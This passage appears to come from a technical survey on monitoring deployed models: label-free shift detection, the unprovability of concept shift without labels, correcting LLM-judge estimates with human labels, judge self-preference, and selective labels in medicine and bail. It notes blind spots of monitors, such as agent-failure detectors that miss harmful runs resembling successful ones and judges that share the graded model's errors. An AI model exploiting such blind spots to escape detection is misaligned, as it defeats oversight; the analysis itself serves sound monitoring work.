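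Nguyen and colleagues then used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. When they trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, the model's performance hardly fell, so any alarm was a false positive. D3M had a low false positive rate at a 5% significance level and did better than the methods it was compared with. The paper shows these rates in charts, without exact figures. In a second test, they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger group. Performance fell sharply, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the change. This test shows little about D3M's advantage, since a simple check of patients' ages would also have raised an alarm.

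The mathematical guarantee for D3M assumes that the correct answer for each input is the same before and after deployment. Even when that holds, D3M can miss a harmful shift if the plausible models already disagree as much on familiar cases as on new ones, which is more likely when the deployed model is poorly trained. D3M can also raise an alarm about a harmless shift if the deployed model classifies every new case correctly but another model that fits the training data equally well disagrees with it.

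### Sequential detection with predicted errors

D3M judges one batch at a time. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) had already studied continuous monitoring without labels, but only for changes in how common each outcome is. To cover more kinds of shift, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's supervised monitor in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), replacing the true errors with predicted ones.

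The method trains a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. These estimators were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors in most tests. The method therefore uses them only to mark cases as suspect. It sets the cut-off on labelled data so that, for example, at most a fifth of the cases marked as suspect had small errors.

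Suppose 10% of the labelled cases were suspect, and a fifth of those (2% of all labelled cases) were false suspects. If 16% of live cases are suspect, the method subtracts the 2% and infers that at least 14% have large errors, before allowing for chance. It then computes an anytime-valid lower bound on the share of live cases with large errors, and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds the share in the labelled data by more than a set tolerance.

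The subtraction is valid only if false suspects make up no more than 2% of cases in live use. Amoukou and colleagues checked this with the true labels and found that it held in only about half of the shifts they tested. In the rest, false suspects exceeded the limit slightly, often by less than one percentage point. A wider tolerance could cover the excess, but an operator without labels doesn't know how wide to make it.

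The assumption also protects only against false alarms. If the model starts making mistakes on cases that used to be easy, the error estimator still marks those cases as safe. The share of suspects stays the same, so the monitor does not raise an alarm even though the assumption holds.

In experiments with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have detected with true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the predicted errors were fed straight into the original monitor, it detected 67% of these shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. The researchers also trained models on 2014 census data from individual US states to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and applied them to other states and later years. There, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

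In a comparison on health-survey data, using the largest batches, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The new method detected 74% of harmful shifts, and 4% of its alarms were false. Every shift in the D3M table was harmful, so Detectron's high scores there don't show how often it raises alarms about harmless shifts.

### Why concept shift is undetectable without assumptions

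Two hypothetical hospitals use the same readmission model and discharge 1,000 patients each. The two sets of patient records are identical, so the model produces the same scores and flags 200 patients at each hospital.

- At hospital A, 120 of the flagged patients return within 30 days, and so do 80 of the other 800. The model makes 80 false alarms and misses 80 patients, an error rate of 16%.
- At hospital B, 60 of the flagged patients return, and so do 140 of the others. The model makes 140 false alarms and misses 140 patients, an error rate of 28%.

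Every label-free statistic is computed from the inputs, the model, the older data and perhaps some random numbers, all of which are the same at both hospitals. A drift test, ATC, D3M, the error estimator and any future label-free method must therefore give results with the same distribution at both. If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising an alarm at hospital A, where nothing is wrong, it also has a 5% chance at hospital B. The total number of readmissions is also the same at both hospitals, at 200.

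The argument holds however much data the hospitals collect, and it also applies to a language model's internal activity, which the model computes from the same inputs. Concept shift, a change in P(*Y* | *X*) alone, is therefore undetectable without labels or further assumptions. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the model, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift determine P(*Y* | *X*).

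The choice of assumption can change the estimated error rate even when the inputs do shift. Suppose a clinic's model diagnoses flu in everyone with a cough. At first 20% of patients have flu, and a cough is present in 80% of patients with flu and 20% of those without it. The model's error rate is 20%. Then the share of patients with a cough rises from 32% to 50%. If it rose because a pharmacist now sees some of the patients without a cough, the chance that a coughing patient has flu is still 50%, and the error rate rises to about 28%. If it rose because of a flu outbreak, half of the patients now have flu and the error rate stays at 20%. The model's inputs are the same in both cases, so the clinic needs outside knowledge to choose between the estimates.

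A model can also cause concept shift by changing outcomes. Suppose nurses start calling patients with high scores, and the chance of readmission for patients with a certain kind of record falls from 40% to 30%. Their records at discharge look the same as before, so a label-free monitor can't detect that the scores now overstate the risk, or whether the calls helped, did nothing or made things worse. Adding the calls to the data would show whom the nurses called, but not whether the calls worked. Fewer readmissions may eventually change inputs such as the number of recent hospital stays, but that evidence is late and indirect.

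### Do real failures show in the inputs?

Defenders of label-free monitoring can accept this proof and reply that pure concept shift is rare, because a new scanner, a different group of patients or a broken data feed changes the inputs as well as the model's performance. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) reports accurate detection of concept drift in simulations. Since no label-free method can detect a change in P(*Y* | *X*) alone, this success must depend on changes that also affect something the monitor can measure. The proof guarantees that label-free monitors will miss pure concept shift, so simulations of it, such as Solozobov's fraud test and the one in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), cannot show how often it occurs in practice.

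The evidence from natural shifts is mixed. D3M's results on tissue slides support the defenders, since a change of hospital altered both the images and the model's accuracy. But in the census test, Amoukou and colleagues' method missed about half of the harmful shifts. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients well, but their probabilities became less accurate, partly because the relation between patients' characteristics and the outcome had changed. An input monitor could have missed that part of the decline.

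How often a model's failures are visible in its inputs probably depends on the task. A slide that shows cancer will still show cancer next year, so a model that reads slides is most likely to fail because the slides start to look different. Readmission, fraud and loan defaults depend on how people and institutions behave, which can change while the records a model uses look the same. Many of the tests that favour label-free methods use images, where it is most plausible to assume that P(*Y* | *X*) is stable.

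A label-free monitor may miss a change even when it is fully visible in the inputs. Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the images that a classifier received, until its running average error passed the permitted level at step 600. A monitor that received one true label per step raised an alarm at about step 800. A label-free monitor from earlier work, which relied on assumptions they called "difficult to validate", raised no alarm during the test. This was one experiment with one label-free method, but the conditions should have suited it.

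Similar monitors now exist for AI agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) sets its alarm at a high quantile of the scores from trusted, successful runs, much as D3M does with familiar cases. This method needs no examples of failure, but someone still has to decide which runs were successful. A harmful run that closely resembles a successful one would not set off the alarm.

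An alarm from a label-free monitor is therefore a good reason to collect some labels, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence against concept shift. A modest number of labels can greatly improve detection. If the two hospitals each checked the outcomes of 100 randomly chosen patients, they would expect about 16 errors at hospital A and 28 at hospital B. An alarm set at 23 or more errors would have a false alarm rate of about 4% and would detect the problem at hospital B about 89% of the time.

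## Combining a few true labels with many machine judgements

Checking 100 random patients at each hospital would reveal the problem because the model's errors are common. Harmful answers from a chatbot may be a hundred times rarer, and people can't read enough conversations to find many of them. Operators therefore often use a judge model, an AI model that grades another system's outputs, and have people check a small share of the cases. Judge models are cheap enough to run on every conversation, but they make systematic mistakes. Operators can use a few human labels to correct those mistakes if they choose the cases carefully.

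### Why a judge's raw rate is biased

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 of the harmful conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 10,890 in total. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful, and the flagged share of all conversations, 1.09%, is about eleven times the true rate of harm, 0.1%.

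In general, if θ is the true prevalence, *r* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the share of cases that the judge flags is

*p* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

Grading more conversations makes *p* more precise, but *p* is still not the true rate of the behaviour. Whether it is too high or too low depends on how common the behaviour is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its acceptance rate overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is higher.

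The raw rate is also a poor guide to trends. If the harm in the example doubled to 2 in 1,000, the number of flags would rise by only 8%, to 11,780. If the harm stayed the same but the judge's false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the number would rise to 11,889. An update to the judge, or a new topic that it tends to misclassify, could easily raise the false positive rate by that much.

Pinterest has this problem when it estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe its system, which uses a language model to label a sample every day, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid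 false positives. When the measured prevalence jumps, staff rerun the labelling and send the cases that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the rise as real.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the operator knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.1%, which is the true prevalence.

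The operator has to estimate *r* and *f* from cases with human labels, and small errors matter when harm is rare. If the operator uses a false positive rate of 1.1% when the true rate is 1%, the estimated prevalence is −0.01%, which is impossible. If it uses 0.9%, the estimate is 0.21%, about twice the true prevalence. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 harmless cases with human labels. A random sample of 38,000 conversations would contain about 38 harmful ones, and counting them would give the prevalence to within about 0.03 points, while the corrected estimate would have a margin of error more than three times as wide.

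Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats a plain average of the same number of human labels. The judge must be accurate, and the correction helps most when the behaviour occurs in about half of cases. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Human labels alone gave more precise estimates than the correction did with any of the judges, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to help.

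Researchers who use the correction often have few labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs taken from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so its false positive rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%. That range may be adequate for something common, but it would be useless for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

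### Random samples and the rule of three

An operator can also do without the judge and have people label a random sample. If they find no harm in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its prevalence is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, where θ is the prevalence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no harm in 3,000 random conversations therefore puts the upper limit at about 0.1%. To show that a harm occurs less than once in a million conversations, people would have to read about three million and find no cases.

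The same arithmetic limits alarms for individual cases. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns a judge's scores for each step of an agent's work into an alarm with a guaranteed limit on its false alarm rate. The method sets its threshold using past runs known to have succeeded. To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 such runs, and for a rate of 0.1% it needs 2,995. With fewer runs, it never raises an alarm. The method counts a run as successful if the final output is correct, even if the agent acted unsafely along the way.

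Using a judge's flags to choose which cases people label can make human labelling more efficient. In stratified sampling, the operator divides cases into groups, samples each group at its own rate and weights the results by the groups' true sizes. In the example, a random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three harmful ones. If people instead read 1,500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged conversations, they would find about 124 harmful ones among the flagged, or 8.3%. Flagged conversations make up 1.09% of traffic, so harmful conversations that the judge flags make up about 0.09% of all traffic, plus or minus 0.015 percentage points.

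The harms that the judge misses are much harder to measure. The unflagged group contains 100 harmful conversations among 989,110, so a sample of 1,500 will probably contain none. The rule of three then shows only that at most about 0.2% of the group is harmful. The total harm rate could be from about 0.08% to 0.3%, and most of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. Moving more labels to the flagged group would increase that uncertainty.

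Pinterest uses a smoother version of this design. It samples each item with a chance proportional to the item's views multiplied by a risk score from another model, plus a small constant so that no item has zero chance. It then gives each sampled item a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection, which removes the bias towards risky content. For the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn in proportion to views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with moderate use, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected then had very large weights.

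Results from such samples mean little without the weights. In the stratified example, 124 harmful conversations out of 3,000 is 4.1%, which is neither the rate among flagged conversations nor the rate in traffic. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of real chat messages, avoids this mistake by calculating every traffic rate from 1,227 proportionally sampled messages and leaving out another 373 selected for difficulty with memory. Agreement figures also depend on the sample. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a judge that looked for psychological risk factors in chatbot responses agreed with a human annotator on 92.4% of labels, but the paper warns that this figure describes a deliberately balanced sample and not the whole population. In random traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect annotator 99.9% of the time.

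### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more general way to combine the two kinds of label in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. If *Y* is the true label and *Ŷ* the judge's label, then on average

*Y* = *Ŷ* + (*Y* − *Ŷ*).

The operator estimates the first term from many cases without human labels, and the second from a small random sample labelled by both people and the judge. For example, a judge might mark 9% of 100,000 unlabelled answers as wrong. In a random sample of 1,000 answers, people mark 11% as wrong and the judge marks 8%. The judge's rate is 3 points too low in the sample, so the estimate is 9% + (11% − 8%) = 12%.

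The estimate is higher than the 11% that people found because the judge marked errors at a lower rate in the sample than in the full set. The sample therefore probably had a slightly lower error rate than the full set, and the method adjusts for that.

The precision the judge adds depends on how often it disagrees with people about individual cases. If they disagree on 5% of the 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 2,000 answers to get the same precision. If they disagree on 15%, the margin grows to 2.4 points, and the operator would do better to use the human labels alone.

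A later version called PPI++ reduces this risk by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled cases − judge's rate on labelled cases).

A weight of 1 gives the original method's estimate, which is 12% in the example, and a weight of 0 gives the rate in the human labels alone, which is 11%. The operator chooses the weight that minimises the expected variance. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the best weight falls towards zero as a judge gets worse, and that the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable because it divides by a number close to zero.

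Even a good judge barely improves the estimate when harm is rare. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, at a prevalence of 0.1%, the best weight is about 0.08 and reduces the variance by only 7%. Most of the judge's flags are false, so its flag rate reveals little about the true rate. For rare harms, a judge is more useful for choosing which cases people should read.

### Monitoring with prediction-powered estimates

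Zhang and colleagues built their monitor by putting prediction-powered estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's supervised test. At each step, the monitor receives some cases with true labels and more without, and a second model labels all of them. The monitor first uses the second model's labels to estimate the average error on the cases without true labels. It then corrects this estimate by adding the average difference, on the cases with true labels, between the true error and the error estimated from the second model's labels. The rest of the test, including the alarm rule, stays the same.

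The chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most δ. This holds however inaccurate the labelling model is, because the cases with true labels cancel its average error, though a bad model can delay an alarm. The monitor can also adjust how much weight it gives to the machine labels, provided that it sets each weight using only earlier data.

In the language-model experiment described earlier, the supervised monitor raised its alarm at about step 530, some 250 steps after the running error rate passed the permitted level. The prediction-powered monitor, which also received 15 unlabelled questions per step, was faster, especially with a more accurate labelling model:

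| Labelling model | Average step of alarm |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1, the delay fell from about 250 steps to 170. In repeated runs without a harmful change, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target. In the test with increasingly noisy images, the label-free monitor never raised an alarm, while the prediction-powered monitor raised one at about step 760, some 40 steps before the supervised monitor.

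The improvement is useful but modest, partly because the machine labels widen the range of possible estimates, which loosens the bound. The experiment also supplied every true label immediately, whereas a real monitor would have to wait for people to review the cases.

### What the human labels must satisfy

The operator must draw the labelled cases at random from current traffic, or know each case's chance of selection and correct for it. Suppose people label only conversations that users rated badly, and mark 40% of them as wrong, while the judge marks 25% of the same conversations as wrong. Adding that 15-point gap to the judge's overall rate of 9% gives an estimate of 24%, even if the true rate is 12%.

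Old labels cause a different error. If the behaviour becomes more common but the judge's error rates stay the same, prediction-powered inference with old labels detects only a fraction of the change, equal to the judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, a rise from 10% to 20% would look like a rise to 15%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would recover the full rise, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it, but it has this advantage only if the judge makes the same kinds of error as before.

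Fiedler tested that assumption by using a judge, Mistral Large, to compare two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, so its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval did not include the true difference. An operator who reuses a judge's old error rates after updating the chatbot could likewise mistake an improvement for a decline.

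An average correction can also leave in place errors that follow a pattern. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that language models used to label online comments created a false link between addressing someone as "you" and the escalation of an argument. Correcting for the models' measured error rates did not remove the false link, because the link depended on where in a conversation the errors occurred. The paper recommends checking labels separately for each part of the structure being studied. A chatbot operator who wants to know whether harm increases in long conversations would need human labels from both short and long ones.

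Finally, the human labels must be right. Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge towards the human labels, so if reviewers miss a third of the errors, an estimate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of 18%. Collecting more labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If a harm occurs in about 1 in 1,000 conversations, a reviewer who wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations would roughly double its apparent prevalence, just as a judge with the same error rate would. Seeing the AI's answer can also influence the reviewer's judgement.

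### Judges that share the model's mistakes

Using a model to grade its own answers seems risky. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question with the authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was about half as large.

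Model judges can favour their own outputs even when the grading criteria are strict. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that a program could check, such as whether code passed a test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed requirement as met when the output was their own. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own output as with other models' output, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. Using a panel of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

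Other researchers doubt that judges favour themselves. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge's wrong answers tend to be on questions that are hard for it to grade. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judge often chose that one too. This explained an average of about 90% of the self-preference measured in four earlier studies. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models graded selections of story constraints, which have no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the selections didn't have labels showing who had made them, but the models gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

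These findings are compatible if some apparent favouritism arises because the judge makes the same errors as the model it grades. A model that has learned something false about a drug will write a wrong answer and then grade it as correct, while an outside judge may notice the mistake. Ansari and colleagues compare judges on the same answer, so their measure would count this as self-preference. Whatever the cause, monitoring with a judge based on the deployed model is likely to miss some of that model's errors.

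A judge from another company can have the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

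*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten small open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the three leading models alone had a more accurate majority vote than the mixed panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

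Agreement among judges can't replace human labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating accuracy from agreement usually assume independent errors, and that they can't detect a mistake all the judges make consistently because the judges still agree. Human labels on a random sample do reveal such mistakes, and prediction-powered inference then uses those labels to correct for them on average. When harms are rare, however, the shared mistakes end up among the unflagged conversations, where people are least likely to find them.

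### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Developers can estimate some rare behaviours by sampling from the model itself instead of waiting for them in live traffic. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts importance sampling, a method from physics that makes a rare output more likely and then corrects for the change. Suppose an output has a probability of 1 in a million, and an altered sampling process produces it 1 time in 10. If each occurrence is 100,000 times more likely than under the original model, it receives a weight of 1/100,000. A thousand samples would contain about 100 occurrences, and dividing their total weight by 1,000 would give an estimate of about 1 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of outputs to find a few occurrences.

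Their sampling process repeatedly cuts a text short, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. They demonstrated it on a small model trained on children's stories, estimating how often it wrote text that was unusually hard to read. A program can calculate readability exactly, but to study harmful advice, developers would need a judge's score, and a search for high scores could find the judge's false positives as easily as real harm.

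These estimates also apply to particular prompts, so an operator needs to know how often users send such prompts. Dorman and colleagues describe 2025 work by Jones and colleagues, who used a small set of test prompts to predict how often rare behaviours of Claude models would occur across a much larger set. The prediction can be wrong if users' questions change after the test, so the operator would still have to compare it with a random sample of live conversations.

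## Outcomes seen only for some cases

An operator who samples conversations for human review chooses which cases get labels. In lending, bail and medicine, the decision about a case often determines whether it can have a label. A loan applicant the bank refuses can't default, a defendant the judge detains can't skip the trial, and a patient whose scan looks clear rarely has a biopsy. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name in machine learning.

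When a model makes or guides a decision, it also determines which of its errors anyone can see. A bank sees which of the loans its model approved go bad, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the model becomes too strict and starts refusing reliable borrowers, the default rate among approved loans may fall, and a monitor that tracks defaults would show an improvement.

### Verification bias

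Medical statisticians call their version of the problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Suppose a model reads scans from 1,000 patients. Doctors biopsy all 100 patients the model flags and 45 of the 900 it doesn't.

| Group | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Weight | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
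| Not flagged | 900 | 45 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the model flagged 60 of the 61 with cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. But doctors biopsied only 45 of the unflagged patients, or one in 20. If those 45 were typical, the one cancer found among them suggests about 20 among all the unflagged patients, so the model caught 60 of about 80 cancers, or 75%.

Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the model leaves unflagged, is underestimated instead. Of the 84 patients whom biopsies found to be healthy, 44 were unflagged, a specificity of 52%. With the weights, specificity is 880 of 920, or 96%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern: studies that give the reference test only to patients with positive results overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity.

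The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a single patient. If the 45 biopsies had found no cancer, the estimate would be 100%. Two cancers would make it 60%, and three would make it 50%. A 95% interval for the number of missed cancers runs from 1 to about 100, so the true sensitivity could be from about 37% to 98%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same instability in a simulated screening study. When they tried different numbers of observed misses in a single dataset, none higher than 4, the corrected score for ranking patients ranged from 0.550, barely better than chance, to 0.852.

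More biopsies would make the estimate more precise, but more people without cancer would have an invasive test. If doctors biopsied 450 randomly chosen unflagged patients and found 10 cancers, the estimate would still be 75%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 66–82%. About 440 of those patients would have been biopsied without having cancer.

Doctors may instead use a weaker reference standard for patients who seem healthy. In PIOPED, a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive test. The researchers judged the other 74 to be free of clots because no evidence of one appeared later. This avoids a risky procedure, but a scan that missed a clot would count as correct if the clot never caused noticeable symptoms.

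### Inverse propensity weighting

The weight of 20 in the example is 1 divided by 0.05, the chance that an unflagged patient had a biopsy. This chance is the propensity, and the general method is called inverse propensity weighting. For *n* cases, with or without labels, it estimates the average loss as

(1/*n*) × Σ *D*ᵢ*L*ᵢ ÷ *e*(*X*ᵢ).

Here *D*ᵢ is 1 if case *i* has a label and 0 if not, *L*ᵢ is the loss on that case, and *e*(*X*ᵢ) is the propensity for cases with the same recorded features. A patient with a propensity of 0.05 has a 1 in 20 chance of being labelled and counts 20 times if labelled, so each patient counts once on average. If the loss is 1 for a missed cancer and 0 otherwise, the formula gives 20/1,000, meaning the model misses a cancer in 2% of all patients.

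The method requires positivity, meaning every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. It also requires that no unrecorded reason for the decision is related to the outcome. Statisticians call labels that meet the second requirement "missing at random", a confusing name because the decision may depend on anything in the records.

Suppose doctors chose the 45 unflagged patients because they looked unwell, but didn't record this. The table would look the same even if the other 855 patients had no cancers at all, in which case the original figure of 98% would be right and the correction wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this difficulty for models that look for acute heart disease in electrocardiograms, where the decision to test a patient also depends on clinical information the model doesn't receive. After a cardiac arrest, doctors' expectations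 of recovery influence treatment, and treatment determines whether anyone can observe a recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that unmeasured bedside factors make correction hard to justify in that setting.

Positivity fails when everyone follows the model. If doctors biopsy every flagged patient and nobody else, the propensity for unflagged patients is zero, and weighting can't make up for their missing labels. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of credit scoring, explains that strictly following the model does satisfy the requirement about unrecorded reasons. A lender that always follows its model knows exactly why it made each decision. Staff who override the model may restore positivity by creating labels for applicants it would have refused, but they often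 do so because of something that isn't in the model's data, which introduces unrecorded reasons.

A tiny propensity is almost as troublesome as zero because it produces unstable weights like those in Pinterest's simulation. For this reason, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes "strict overlap", which keeps propensities away from zero, when it calculates a single answer. If decision-makers may have used unrecorded information, it gives a range for some measures. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling for binary diagnostic tests* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) tries to reduce the extra variance of an earlier weighting method, but better resampling can't show why doctors chose certain patients.

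An operator can also monitor performance only for particular kinds of case. Feng and colleagues note that this can require weaker positivity assumptions than monitoring overall performance. For example, the clinic could reliably monitor the share of flagged patients who have cancer, but not the share of cancers that the model misses.

### Contraction and the bail studies

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges see similar defendants. Some judges release a larger share than others, so one judge might have released a defendant whom another detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction.

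Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 120 fail to return to court. A strict judge with 1,000 similar cases releases 800, of whom 80 fail to return. Contraction compares a model with the strict judge as follows:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released.
2. Remove the 100 whom the model ranks as most likely to fail. This leaves 800, the number the strict judge released.
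3. Count the failures among the 800. If 60 of the 100 removed defendants had failed, 60 failures remain, compared with the strict judge's 80.

Contraction doesn't need the missing outcomes because it only removes people from a group whose outcomes are all known. For the same reason, it can't test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, and it gives noisy results if that judge heard few cases. It also tests a combination of judge and model, so the model benefits from the judge's decisions. The 100 defendants whom the judge detained stay detained, even if the model would have released some of the most dangerous among them.

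Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied these ideas to New York City bail cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without more failures. For these figures, they had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. Their contraction tests, which did not need this step, also favoured the algorithm over stricter judges.

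Judges may have detained some people because of things they noticed in court, which would make released defendants with similar records safer than those detained. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they did so. This suggests that private information seldom improved decisions in that setting. It doesn't show that judges' reasons were unrelated to the outcomes, which filling in the missing labels requires.

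Other methods of filling in missing labels make different assumptions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five methods, including one that assumes every detained defendant would have failed to appear and another that copies the outcomes of the most similar released defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree. If the experts share a prejudice, those labels will reflect it, and a model monitored against them would score better for repeating it.

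In the example, the lenient judge released 100 more people than the strict one and had 40 more failures, a rate of 40% for the extra releases. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show when such a ratio gives the failure rate for all defendants with the same recorded features. This requires that any unrecorded facts that affect how differently the judges treat a defendant be unrelated to the defendant's risk. They consider this assumption too strong for most purposes. If all the defendants in the example had the same recorded features, it would imply an overall failure rate of 40%. But at most 220 of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants could have failed to return, even if every detained one had. The true rate must therefore be between 12% and 22%.

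Many studies of lenient and strict judges also assume that the judges rank defendants by risk in the same order and differ only in how much risk they accept. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024) developed a test of the design's assumptions in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, and the test rejected them for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. Contraction doesn't need judges to agree on a ranking, since it uses only the outcomes of people whom the lenient judge released. But the assumption matters for predicting what would happen if strict judges released more people.

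*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) uses New York bail data to estimate misconduct under two release policies. For a policy of releasing everyone, the paper obtains a useful range for the misconduct rate. For a quota that makes the strictest 90% of judges release as many people as the most lenient 10%, the data place no limit on misconduct among the extra people released, because the judges might choose people whom no judge had released before. The paper obtains a useful range for the quota only by assuming a limit on how often judges disagree, based on data from São Paulo panels where several judges decided the same cases.

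### Reject inference in lending

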